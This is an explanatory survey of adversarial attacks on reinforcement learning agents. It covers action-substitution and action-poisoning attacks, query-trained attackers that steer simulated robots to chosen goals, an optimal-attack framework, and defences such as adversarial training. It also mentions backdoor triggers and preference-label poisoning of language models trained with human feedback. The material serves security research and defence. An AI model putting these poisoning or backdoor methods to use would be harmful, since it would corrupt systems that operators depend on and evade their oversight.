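# Targeted action-space attacks and black-box action poisoning against reinforcement learning agents

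## How a learning agent works and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers have applied it to board and video games, robot navigation, automated driving and recommendation systems. In each case, the agent only chooses an action, such as "brake" or "show this article". A motor, a network link or another program carries out the action, and anyone who controls that step can substitute a different one. Specialists in physical control systems call this an actuation attack.

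An attacker who replaces the actions of a trained agent can push it somewhere its policy would not take it, which is called an action attack. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained such an attacker against simulated robots that navigate to a goal, in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If the agent is still learning, replacing its actions also corrupts what it learns, because it learns from results that its own choices did not produce. Liu and Lai (2021) named this action poisoning in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is an attacker who can alter a self-driving car's brake signal.

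### A cart on a track

The usual mathematical model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. In a toy example, a cart sits on a track with three positions, 1, 2 and 3, and a wall at each end. At each step, a controller (the agent) chooses one of three moves, left, stay or right. A move into a wall leaves the cart where it is. Each step gives a reward that depends on where the cart ends up: 0.2 at position 1, 0.5 at position 2 and 0.8 at position 3. An episode lasts three steps, after which the cart returns to position 2 and a new episode begins.

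In Liu and Lai's notation, the process consists of a set of states S (here the positions), a set of actions A (the moves), a number of steps per episode H, a function P that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a function R that gives the average reward, between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got there. On the track, a move from a given position always has the same result. Liu and Lai ran their experiments in a larger, less predictable environment with ten positions in a ring and five moves, where at every step there is some chance that the agent lands at random on a nearby position instead of the intended one.

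A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action if chance plays a part. Two functions measure how good it is:

```
V_h(s)    = E[ r_h + r_(h+1) + ... + r_H ],  from state s at step h, following π
Q_h(s, a) = the same, but with action a at step h and π only afterwards
```

E stands for the average over chance. Take the policy "always stay", with the cart at position 2 and three steps to go. V is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Q for "right" is 2.4, because a single move to position 3 earns 0.8 three times over, and Q for "left" is 0.6. So "right" would improve on this policy, and indeed always going right is a best policy here, worth 2.4 from position 2. (For tasks with no fixed end, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1, so that the sum stays finite.)

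A deployed agent uses a fixed policy to choose an action in each state, and later outcomes don't change that policy. A learning agent starts without knowing P or R. It tries actions, keeps a running estimate of their value, and shifts towards those that have earned more reward. A table can hold these estimates for a short track, but when there are too many states for a table, deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network.

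### Regret, and why good learners are easy to lead

Researchers grade a learner by its regret, the total reward it gives up by not following the best policy from the start:

```
Regret(K) = sum over episodes k = 1 ... K of [ V_best(s_k) − V_πk(s_k) ]
```

Here s_k is the starting state of episode k and πk is the policy the learner used in that episode. A controller that stays at position 2 forever loses 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 in every episode, so its regret grows linearly. A good learner has sublinear regret, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, if a learner's regret stays below √K, it has lost at most 100 in total after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode. After a million episodes, the average is at most 0.001.

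Such a guarantee concerns the rewards that reach the learner, and the learner cannot tell an environment without an attacker from one with an attacker. The original environment and the attacker together form a new environment. Suppose the attacker wants to keep the cart in the middle. Its target policy is "right" at position 1 and "stay" at positions 2 and 3. Whenever the controller picks something else, the attacker sends "left" to the motor. From position 2, choosing "right" now takes the cart to position 1 and gives a reward of 0.2. Even if the controller then follows the target policy, its total reward is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2, compared with 1.5 for staying. The same calculation at the other positions shows that every departure from the target policy lowers the total reward by at least 0.3.

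The regret guarantee now helps the attacker, because it limits how often the controller departs from the target policy. If each of N departures adds at least 0.3 to the total loss, and that loss is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes, then N is at most 333 out of 30,000 steps. After a million episodes, N is at most 3,333 out of three million steps. The controller has settled on staying at position 2, where its true reward is 1.5 per episode instead of the 2.4 it could have earned.

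In general, the number of departures is at most the regret bound divided by the least regret a departure can add. Liu and Lai prove a bound of this form for an attacker who knows the environment, with the minimum gap as that least regret. If the attacker must discover the most damaging substitute as it goes along, the environment seems to change between episodes, and the learner needs a guarantee on its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy for each episode separately. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works inside, so the attacker need not know the algorithm. A better learner is, if anything, easier to attack, because a smaller regret bound means fewer departures to punish. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same reasoning to altered rewards and says the learner's efficiency will "backfire" under attack. Learners built on neural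 networks generally have no regret guarantee, so for them the argument gives good reason to expect the attack to work but doesn't prove that it will.

### Four places to interfere

Each step of interaction involves several exchanges of information, and an attacker can interfere with any of them. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four: the true state, the victim's observation of it, the action and the reward. Suppose the cart is at position 2, and the controller currently moves right at positions 1 and 2 and stays at position 3.

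| Altered item | What the attacker does | What really happens | What the victim records |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Shoves the cart to 1 before the controller looks | Controller goes right; cart reaches 2; reward 0.5 | This step correctly, but the previous move seems to have ended at 1 |
| Observation | Reports position 3 | Controller stays; cart remains at 2; reward 0.5 | Staying at 3 pays 0.5 |
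| Action | Turns "right" into "left" | Cart reaches 1; reward 0.2 | Going right from 2 leads to 1 and pays 0.2 |
| Reward | Reports 0 instead of 0.8 | Cart reaches 3 | Going right from 2 leads to 3 and pays 0 |

When an attacker alters the action, the victim sees the cart's true position, 1, and the true reward, 0.2, but credits "right" with what "left" did. When an attacker alters the reward, the victim sees the cart's true movement but receives a false reward. A false reward has no effect on a deployed agent that no longer learns from rewards and whose policy reads only the state, but the other three interventions can still redirect it.

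Attackers can rarely change things freely, even at the point they control, because some changes are physically impossible and others would reveal the attack. McMahan and colleagues therefore allow only changes from a predefined set, which may depend on what has already happened in the step. For example, a falsified camera image may have to look much like the real one.

A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the field a little differently, with categories for attacks on states, actions, rewards and the model itself. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who changes the rewards or the transition function P, so that the same action leads to a different state.

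### Why a swapped action is the weaker tool

An attacker who rewrites rewards can choose any value, unless the range is limited, but one who swaps actions influences the reward only indirectly, because the environment determines the reward for the substituted action. Liu and Lai (2020) make this point in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* for bandit problems, the simplest case of learning by trial and error, which have actions and rewards but no states.

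On the track, the attacker can only make "right" from position 2 look like "left" or "stay". That was enough to keep the cart in the middle. But suppose the target policy is to stay put everywhere, including at position 1, where staying gives a reward of 0.2, the lowest on the track. If the controller tries "right" there, the most the attacker can do is hold the cart against the wall, which also gives 0.2. "Right" then looks as bad as "stay" but never worse, so the learner has no reason to settle on "stay". An attacker who controlled rewards freely could make "stay" the better choice by giving "right" a reward of −1.

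The claim that action attacks are weaker than reward attacks holds fully only when the attacker can set any reward, and rewards often have natural limits. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers rewards that must stay between 0 and 1 and an attacker who leaves the target actions untouched. It proves that reward changes alone then fail for some combinations of environment and target policy, and that action changes alone also fail for some. Without the limit, reward changes always suffice. On the track, staying at position 1 for three steps earns 0.6. If the attacker can push the reward for "right" no lower than 0, the controller still ends up at position 2, where two steps of staying earn 1.0. Changing the reward does not stop the cart from moving to the better position, but swapping the action can.

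Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker may change the transition function, which is always a stronger attack than swapping actions. Rangi and colleagues describe changing the transition function as replacing the victim's action with one that need not belong to the action set.

A deployed agent is difficult to attack for a different reason. It sees the true state after every perturbation, and a well-trained agent responds to that state. If an attacker pushes the cart from position 2 to position 1, the controller moves right at the next step. Lee and colleagues call this a correcting force. They expect it to make targeted action attacks harder than attacks on observations, where the victim can be wrong about its position at every step and so doesn't resist.

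### Attack cost and attack loss

For poisoning a learner, Liu and Lai count two things over K episodes of H steps:

```
Cost(K, H) = sum over all steps of 1( ã ≠ a )
Loss(K, H) = sum over all steps of 1( a ≠ π†(s) )
```

Here a is the action the victim chose, ã is the action the environment received, and π† is the target policy. 1( ) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Cost is the number of interventions, and loss is the number of steps at which the victim still chooses an action the attacker does not want.

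An attack can have a small loss and still require far too many interventions. Suppose the attacker wants the controller to choose "stay" at position 2 and swaps "stay" and "right" there. The controller soon discovers that "stay" takes the cart to position 3, and learns to choose it. The loss is small, but the attacker has to intervene in practically every episode for as long as the cart runs, and the cart still collects its full reward. Liu and Lai reject this kind of swap for both reasons. Their attack leaves the victim alone whenever it chooses the target action. Interventions then happen only at steps that already count towards the loss, so the number of interventions can never exceed the loss, and if the loss is sublinear, the number of interventions is too. The attack that kept the cart in the middle works this way, with at most 333 unwanted choices in 10,000 episodes and therefore at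 most 333 interventions.

These counts have to be adapted for other settings. When the attacker alters rewards, Rangi and colleagues add up the absolute size of the changes. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, requiring an exact match with the target is unrealistic. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore accepts any action within a set distance of the target and counts only actions outside that range as losses. Attack loss is not useful for attacks on a deployed agent, because the agent's policy does not change, so Lee and colleagues count how often the agent reaches the attacker's goal.

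### When, what for, and with what knowledge

Papers on these attacks tend to run together three separate matters: when the attacker acts, what it wants and what it knows.

How long the damage lasts depends on whether the attack comes during training or after deployment. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an attack on a deployed agent doesn't change its policy, so the effect ends when the attacker stops. Poisoning changes the policy the victim learns, so the damage continues after the attack ends, at least until untampered experience corrects it. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, the attacker can finish tampering before training starts. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, alter the actions in such a recording. The same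 approach works on language models trained on human preference labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, look for the smallest set of labels to flip so that training produces the policy the attacker wants.

An attacker's simplest aim is to minimise the victim's reward. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, distinguish this from luring the victim to a chosen end state and from imposing a chosen behaviour throughout. In their example of a self-driving car, an attacker seeking low reward would cause an accident, while one seeking a particular behaviour might make the car slow down at a certain crossing to create congestion, or drive to a shop that profits from the visit. These behaviours don't necessarily reduce the car's reward much, so a defence that only protects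 total reward can miss them. A backdoor is a variant in which the planted behaviour appears only when a trigger is present. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) aims to plant one during training, while the agent continues to learn its intended task.

Knowledge is where the vocabulary misleads most. "White-box" in Liu and Lai's work on action poisoning means that the attacker knows the environment; in Yamabe and colleagues' it means access to the architecture and parameters of the victim's policy. "Black-box" varies even more:

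- Lee and colleagues' attacker has a working copy, or a close substitute, of both the victim and its environment, and can practise on them before the real attack.
- Liu and Lai's attacker starts with nothing and sees only the states, actions and rewards of the victim's live interaction.
- In *CS-GBA* (2026), a backdoor attack on offline learning, the attacker can read the entire dataset and rewrite a small share of it, for instance up to 5 per cent, but cannot touch the training process.
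- Yamabe and colleagues' attacker observes what goes into the victim's policy and what comes out. They also define a "no-box" setting in which it observes only the inputs.

Even the no-box attacker needs the victim to take part while the attacker trains. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) removes this requirement. It prepares its attack from prerecorded demonstrations of safe behaviour, without querying the victim.

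An attacker can make mistakes on a working copy without adding to the attack cost, but every experiment on a live victim is an intervention that counts towards it. A comparison table in Luo and colleagues' paper doesn't show this practical difference. It marks both their own attack and Lee and colleagues' as needing no knowledge of the environment or the agent, although only Lee and colleagues' attack depends on permission to query the victim, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge in their text.

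Sorted by timing, aim and knowledge, the main attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | When, and what it alters | Aim | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Deployment; actions | Chosen goal | Working copy to query |
| McMahan and colleagues | Deployment; any of the four points | Low reward or target policy | Full knowledge, or interaction with the victim |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Deployment; observations | Chosen behaviour | Demonstrations of it; the policy's inputs, with or without outputs |
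| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* | Deployment; observations | Safety violations | Recorded safe behaviour, no queries |
| Liu and Lai (bandits) | Learning; actions | Target action | Live record |
| Liu and Lai (finite states) | Learning; actions | Target policy | Live record |
| Luo and colleagues | Learning; continuous actions | Policy close to a target | Live record |
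| Rangi and colleagues | Learning; actions and rewards | Target policy | Live record |
| *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* | Learning; rewards | Target policy | No prior knowledge of learner or environment |
| He and colleagues | Before offline learning; recorded actions | Low reward | Dataset without rewards, plus a few expert examples |
| *CS-GBA* | Before offline learning; recorded states, actions and rewards | Harmful action on a trigger | Whole dataset |
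| Rathbun and colleagues | Learning; training experience | Chosen behaviour on a trigger | Access during training |

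## An attacker trained by querying a robot's controller

Making a trained agent score badly is easier than driving it to a place the attacker chooses, and Lee's group started with the easier task. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019), the attacker adds small perturbations to the actions of simulated robots to lower their reward. This white-box attacker knows the weights of the victim's neural network and can run the environment in which the victim trained.

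### Lowering the score on a budget

The simpler of the paper's two attacks, Myopic Action Space (MAS), treats each step on its own. The victim chooses an action a_t, which is a list of numbers such as engine thrusts, and the attacker adds a perturbation δ_t:

```
choose δ_t to minimise   R(s_t, a_t + δ_t) + later rewards if the attack stops here
subject to               size of δ_t ≤ b
```

The budget b could represent the energy needed to influence a motor, or the largest change that would go unnoticed. To find δ_t, the attacker has to know how the reward falls as the action changes. It doesn't have the reward function, so it uses the victim's network instead. If the network estimates Q, the attacker moves the action in the direction that lowers Q fastest. If the network outputs probabilities, the attacker moves towards less probable actions, assuming that a well-trained victim favours actions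 that yield high reward. It then shrinks the change to fit the budget.

The second attack, Look-ahead Action Space (LAS), divides a total budget B across a window of H steps. At each step it runs a copy of the victim in a copy of the environment to the end of the window, computes a perturbation for every step, and scales the perturbations to fit what remains of B. It applies only the first perturbation, then plans again from the state the victim actually reaches.

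One test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land using vertical and sideways thrusters. For a fair comparison, MAS received a budget of B/H at every step. With B = 3 and a window of five steps, only LAS lowered the reward. With B = 5, MAS had a noticeable effect and LAS a severe one. The advantage of planning ahead shrank at larger budgets, where both attacks were doing about as much damage as they could.

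LAS also did more damage when it spread its budget over many weaker pushes in a row than when it concentrated it in a few strong bursts. After a burst, the victim had time to recover, for example by firing the upward thrusters before a crash. Repeated pushes moved the lander steadily further from any state it could recover from. An attacker steering the victim to a chosen destination has to overcome these corrections, described earlier, all the way there.

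### Why the victim's network doesn't show the way to a new goal

Suppose a robot has learned to drive to a charger at the north end of a room. Its network rates moves north highly and moves south poorly, so an attacker who wants a low reward pushes the robot south. If the attacker instead wants the robot at a door on the east side, the ratings don't help, because they measure progress towards the charger and the door was not part of the robot's training. Following their gradient downhill takes the robot away from the charger, but not necessarily towards the door.

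Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for abandoning gradients in the 2020 paper, where they call a targeted attack with gradients "considerably non-trivial". An attacker with a copy of the environment, which LAS requires, could try many sequences of pushes and keep the one that ended nearest the door. But it would have to repeat the search on the copy for every new starting point. Lee and colleagues instead train a second agent on the copy until it learns a general rule for pushing.

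### The victim as part of the environment

Because a deployed victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. Together, the victim and its surroundings form an ordinary Markov decision process whose rules don't change over time, so the attacker can use standard reinforcement learning.

In each step, with Env standing for the environment's response:

```
attacker observes    ŝ_t = (s_t, a_t, d_t)
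attacker adds        δ_t, drawn from its own policy π_adv(ŝ_t)
robot moves to       s_(t+1) = Env(s_t, a_t + δ_t)
```

Here s_t is what the victim observes, a_t is the action it has just chosen, and d_t measures the distance to the attacker's goal. The attacker's reward is:

```
r_t = |d_(t−1)| − |d_t| − I     before the robot reaches the attacker's goal
r_t = 1                         when it arrives
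```

I is a penalty that equals 1 if the robot is at the victim's goal and 0 otherwise. The first two terms reward the attacker for progress. If the robot starts 1.5 units away and arrives, the progress rewards add up to roughly 1.5, and the arrival adds 1. A detour adds nothing, because the attacker only regains on the way back what it lost on the way out. The formula doesn't include the victim's reward function, so the attacker only has to recognise when the victim has reached its goal.

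Lee and colleagues assume the attacker has two kinds of access besides the working copy of the victim and its environment. The attacker can read the victim's inputs, outputs or both, and it can change the outputs during the real attack. The paper calls the attack black-box because the attacker never needs the network's weights or architecture.

The working copy is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Each training step takes one query, because the attacker needs the copy's response to a new situation, and each attacker in the experiments trained for five million steps. A fast simulator can run that many steps quickly, but a physical robot that makes ten decisions a second would need almost six days of continuous driving. The attacker also learns to exploit one specific victim. Lee and colleagues expect that it would have to train again if the owner retrained the controller significantly,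 though they did not test this.

### Two simulated robots and two attackers

The experiments use modified versions of two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. In Point-Goal, the robot has one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. In Car-Goal, it has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to drive straight. Every actuator takes a command between −1 and 1. Both robots sense the distance to their goal with simulated lidar.

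Lee and colleagues trained the victims for five million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies. They then trained the attackers with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, repeating the training with five different random seeds. One kind of attacker observed everything in the formula above, and the other observed only the victim's action and d_t.

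In testing, each attacker played ten episodes of 1,000 steps at each of three difficulty levels. Each episode began with one goal for the victim and one for the attacker, placed at random but at least a set distance apart. Whenever the robot reached either goal, a new pair appeared. The table shows how many goals of each kind the robot reached per episode, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Robot and minimum distance | Attacker with state: attacker's goals | Attacker with state: victim's goals | Action-only attacker: attacker's goals | Action-only attacker: victim's goals |
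|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 0.5 | 6.22 ± 5.29 | 2.66 ± 2.90 | 11.12 ± 4.52 | 0.78 ± 1.08 |
| Point, 1.0 | 5.88 ± 5.26 | 2.32 ± 2.85 | 11.28 ± 4.31 | 0.50 ± 1.04 |
| Point, 1.5 | 5.30 ± 5.17 | 1.84 ± 2.58 | 11.30 ± 4.04 | 0.58 ± 0.90 |
| Car, 0.5 | 1.46 ± 1.90 | 3.62 ± 3.36 | 5.46 ± 5.53 | 4.74 ± 4.40 |
| Car, 1.0 | 1.52 ± 2.10 | 3.12 ± 3.27 | 5.20 ± 5.76 | 4.54 ± 4.22 |
| Car, 1.5 | 1.32 ± 1.75 | 3.26 ± 3.42 | 4.76 ± 4.04 | 3.92 ± 5.57 |

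In Point-Goal, the action-only attacker made the robot reach the attacker's goals 11.12 times an episode and the victim's 0.78 times. The counts were closer in Car-Goal, at 5.46 and 4.74. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the car's more complex dynamics, which make it harder to work out how to alter its actions. They also say that the attack gets harder as the goals move farther apart, but the effect is small, and the action-only attacker in Point-Goal did marginally better at greater distances.

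### Does seeing less really help?

Oddly, the attacker with less information did better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the victim's actions already contain what it needs, and that the state only adds noise to the attacker's learning.

The wide spreads call for caution about this result. In Car-Goal, the action-only attacker averaged 5.46 hits with a spread of 5.53. Since a count can't go below zero, a spread that wide means many hits in some episodes and hardly any in others. Training results also varied. In Point-Goal, four of the five action-only attackers learned to earn high rewards, compared with two of the five that also saw the state. In Car-Goal, two action-only attackers showed signs of learning, compared with one that also saw the state.

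In Point-Goal, these counts could explain the whole gap in average score. Twice as many action-only attackers learned, and the action-only group's average score was 1.8 times as high, so the attackers that learned may have been equally good in both groups. In Car-Goal, twice as many learned but the average score was 3.7 times as high, so something else must have contributed.

Luck could also produce such counts. Suppose that six of the ten Point-Goal runs would have succeeded whatever the attacker observed. Dividing the ten runs at random into two groups of five would give a particular group four or more of the successes about one time in four. For Car-Goal, which had three successes, that group would get two or more half the time. Both results would favor the same group this strongly by chance about one time in eight, so the evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive.

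If the effect is real, it must be an effect on learning. An attacker that sees the state can ignore it, so the best possible attacker with the state is at least as good as the best one without it. The experiment measured how readily PPO finds a good attacker within five million steps. Extra inputs could slow that search, as Lee and colleagues propose, because the network has to learn which of them matter.

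Badly scaled inputs might do the same. Ray and colleagues found that some sensor values in Safety Gym become large, and say that shifting and rescaling them may help. The attackers' networks use the hyperbolic tangent between layers, which flattens out for large inputs, so the network hardly responds to further changes. Lee and colleagues list no rescaling among their training settings. But the victims learned well from the same kind of readings on every seed, so scaling can't be the full explanation.

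The action-only attacker also receives more than the victim's actions. It still gets d_t, which the paper describes only as "a distance measure". If d_t includes the direction to the attacker's goal, the attacker knows which way to steer the robot and what the victim is about to do, so the state adds little. In practice, the attacker would need some way to track the robot's position, such as a camera in the room. Replacing the state with random numbers would test the noise explanation directly, and rescaling the inputs or training for longer would test the alternatives. Lee and colleagues report none of these checks.

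The weaker claim is enough for security purposes. An attacker who can intercept the commands sent to the motors and track the robot relative to the chosen goal doesn't also have to break into the sensors.

### Why victims at full throttle resist

Some victims in Car-Goal were much harder to steer than others. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained 15 more victims in Car-Goal, each with its own action-only attacker, and counted how often each victim's commands were exactly −1 or 1 in a 1,000-step run. The more often a victim used these extremes, the less reward its attacker earned by the end of training.

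Clipping is a plausible cause. Control software often replaces a command outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. In an example from the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, commands of 5.0 and −2.0 reach the simulator as 1.0 and −1.0. With clipping, if a victim already commands 1, full speed forwards, pushing the command higher has no effect.

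But clipping takes nothing away from an attacker who can make perturbations of any size. It adds −2, and full speed forwards becomes full speed backwards. In general it can add u − a_t, where u is whatever command it wants the robot to receive, and the victim's choice makes no difference. Extreme actions protect the victim only if the perturbation has a limit too. Suppose that δ must lie between −1 and 1. The commands that can then reach the motor depend on the victim's output and on when the software clips:

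| Victim's output | Software clips before and after the attack | Software clips only after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

An attacker with this limit can halt a robot going at full speed, but can't reverse it. In the last case it can't even slow the robot down, since 5 − 1 is 4 and the software cuts that to 1. A victim whose network produced such outputs would be immune because the software applies the attacker's change before it cuts the value, not after.

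The paper gives no limit on the perturbation and no rule for clipping the sum, so it is unclear which case applied. The victims' actions offer indirect evidence of clipping. The victims draw them from a normal distribution, which almost never produces exactly 1 or −1, yet some victims' actions had those values often enough for a clear pattern to appear, so some software must have clipped their outputs to the range.

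Clipping could also slow the attacker's learning, even if the perturbation has no limit. Early in training, an attacker tries small pushes roughly at random. Against a victim whose action is already at 1, about half of these pushes have no effect, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Clipping therefore probably explains much of the resistance, but it is unclear whether the attackers had no way to turn the robot round or failed to find one. The link between clipping and resistance is also only a correlation, and victims that use maximum-strength actions may differ from the rest in other ways.

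Lee and colleagues compare constant full throttle as a defence to an on-off controller, which shortens the life of physical parts through friction and fatigue. They also note that, by contrast, earlier work on attacks on observations found that policies hold up better when their output changes smoothly with the input. Hardening a controller against altered actions might therefore make it easier to fool through its sensors.

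### Training the victim against its attacker

Lee and colleagues next tried to produce resistant victims on purpose by adversarial training, in which the victim learns while an attacker interferes with it. They tested three versions:

- Victim and attacker both start untrained and learn in alternation.
- A new victim learns from scratch against a trained attacker that no longer changes.
- A trained victim continues its training against a trained attacker.

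Only the last version worked. In the first, the attacker and victim each keep changing while the other learns, so the attacker loses the fixed environment its method depends on. In the second, Lee and colleagues suspect that the attacker was too strong. An untrained victim that never reaches its goal gets no useful signal about how to reach it, while one that has already learned the task can build on what it learned.

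The tests used only victims that had been vulnerable before. With goals at least 0.5 apart, the number of the attacker's goals reached per episode fell from 10.82 ± 3.01 to 6.04 ± 4.89, a drop of 44 per cent, and the number of the victim's goals reached under attack rose from 0.96 to 5.72. The paper's abstract says that the rate of successful attacks fell by half, and the conference version, *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2021), says "approximately 50%". The drop is close to 50 per cent when the goals are at least 1.5 apart.

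The average improvement combines three victims in which the training worked and two in which it failed. If those two stayed as vulnerable as before, the attacker would have reached its goal an average of only about 2.9 times an episode against the other three. For an owner with a single robot, the chance that the training fails may matter more than the average improvement.

The training also made the victims worse at their job when they were not under attack. They reached 11.5 ± 1.97 goals an episode before it and 9.44 ± 3.21 after it, a loss of 18 per cent. Training increases the total number of goals a victim reaches only if the robot spends more than about 30 per cent of its time under attack, and few robots do. The case for the training therefore depends on how much harm the robot could do at the attacker's goal.

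The three hardened victims used extreme commands much more often than before, which fits the earlier correlation. They also resisted new attackers that Lee and colleagues trained specifically against them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) got a different result in *Adversarial Policies*, which studied games between simulated humanoid robots. Their attacker controls the opposing robot and wins by moving in ways that confuse the victim, without altering the victim's commands. Fine-tuning protected a victim against one such opponent, but repeating the attack produced a new opponent that beat it.

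The difference may arise because a victim at full throttle leaves less room for any attacker with a limited push, whatever that attacker has learned, whereas a humanoid used to one strange opponent can still be vulnerable to another. But an attacker's failure to learn is weak evidence that the victim is safe. Even against ordinary victims in Car-Goal, three of the first five action-only attackers had not shown clear signs of learning after five million steps. A stronger attacker would make a better test, and McMahan and colleagues later proved that attacks of this kind can be optimal.

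### What later work has tested

All of this evidence is early and comes from simulation. The attacked policies were small networks, with 64 units in each hidden layer, that controlled two simple robots. The experiments did not include the delays and wear of physical motors, or a monitor to compare the commands the controller sent with those the motors received. Later researchers have developed training methods that make controllers more robust and guards that operate while the robot runs, but these mostly address other attacks.

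In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) also study attacks that push trained agents into behaviours the attacker has chosen. Like Yamabe and colleagues, they warn that defences built around reward can miss these attacks. In Point-Goal, such a defence would detect that the robot had stopped reaching its own goals, but not that it was reaching the attacker's.

Standard robustness tests now also include a milder form of altered actions. Robust Gymnasium's *Action Disruptor* adds random noise or a constant shift to each action before the simulator receives it. This imitates a worn or badly calibrated motor reasonably well, but it imitates an attacker poorly because the disturbance doesn't depend on what the victim is doing. In Lunar Lander, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues compared random perturbations with MAS and LAS on the same budget, against victims that had learned by estimating Q. The random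 perturbations generally did the least damage, so a controller that copes with noise of a given size may still fail against an attacker that chooses its perturbations.

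## The best possible attack on an agent that has stopped learning

Lee and colleagues' experiments measure only how well particular attackers learned to steer a robot. McMahan and colleagues instead study the most that any attacker could achieve against a given victim with a given set of permitted changes. They prove that if the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker's problem is itself a Markov decision process, which they call the meta-MDP. Standard methods for finding a good policy therefore also find the best attack.

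Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already proved this for attackers who falsify observations, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Lee and colleagues' trained attacker uses the same idea for actions. The meta-MDP covers any combination of the four points of interference.

### Four moves in every time step

The meta-MDP splits each time step into four sub-steps. A tilde marks the value the attacker passes on, which may equal the original, and B is the set of changes the attacker can make at that point.

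```
1. sees s             picks s̃ from B(s)            → observation o, drawn from O(s̃)
2. sees s̃, o          picks õ from B(s̃, o)         → victim's action a, drawn from π(õ)
3. sees s̃, õ, a       picks ã from B(s̃, õ, a)      → reward r, drawn from R(s̃, ã)
4. sees s̃, õ, ã, r    picks r̃ from B(s̃, õ, ã, r)   → next state, drawn from P(s̃, ã)
```

The state of the meta-MDP is what the attacker sees, and the action is the change it picks. The victim appears only in line 2, as a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. After line 4, the attacker can discard the time step and start again from the next state.

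The attacker earns nothing in the first three sub-steps and g(s̃, ã, r̃) in the last. McMahan and colleagues give two examples of g:

```
g = −r̃                  to make the victim's reward as low as possible
g = 1( ã = π†(s̃) )      to impose a target policy π†
```

The second version scores the action that the environment receives, whereas Liu and Lai's attack loss counts the victim's own choices. An attacker who can substitute any action therefore gets a perfect score by sending the target action at every step, even if the victim never chooses it. There is also no penalty for intervening. An attacker who wanted to intervene rarely could subtract a fixed amount in line 3 whenever ã differs from a, and the problem would still be a Markov decision process.

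Because one time step now takes four sub-steps, the discount factor γ must become γ^(1/4). With γ = 0.9, each sub-step multiplies later rewards by about 0.974, and four sub-steps together multiply them by 0.9. Without the correction, a reward ten time steps away would count for 0.015 of its value instead of 0.35, and the resulting attack would focus far too much on immediate rewards.

### A pump with two states

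In an attack on actions alone, the attacker passes on everything else unchanged. If the victim also sees the true state, and both its policy and the rewards are deterministic, the four sub-steps reduce to one. The attacker knows from the state what the victim will do and picks a substitute from the permitted set, and the environment responds. The discount factor is then γ again.

Take a pump that is either running or jammed, with γ = 0.9:

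| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Slow | 0.7 | Running |
| Running | Normal | 1.0 | Running |
| Running | Fast | 1.2 | Jammed |
| Jammed | Reset | 0 | Running |

The victim's policy is to run at normal speed and reset after a jam. This is the best policy without an attacker, and from the running state it is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Now suppose that an attacker can turn the speed dial by one notch but can't touch the reset. Let x be the victim's total reward from the running state under the best attack, and y the same from the jammed state. A reset earns nothing and leads back to running, so y = 0.9x. When the victim chooses "normal", the attacker compares three totals:

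```
slow:     0.7 + 0.9x
normal:   1.0 + 0.9x
fast:     1.2 + 0.9y  =  1.2 + 0.81x
```

If the attacker always sends "slow", x = 0.7 + 0.9x, so x = 7. If it always sends "fast", x = 1.2 / 0.19, or about 6.32. Always sending "fast" is the best attack, because with x at 6.32, "slow" would give 6.38 and "normal" 6.68. An attacker that looked only at the next reward would choose "slow". "Fast" first raises the victim's reward from 1 to 1.2, but the jam that follows makes the victim lose a whole step.

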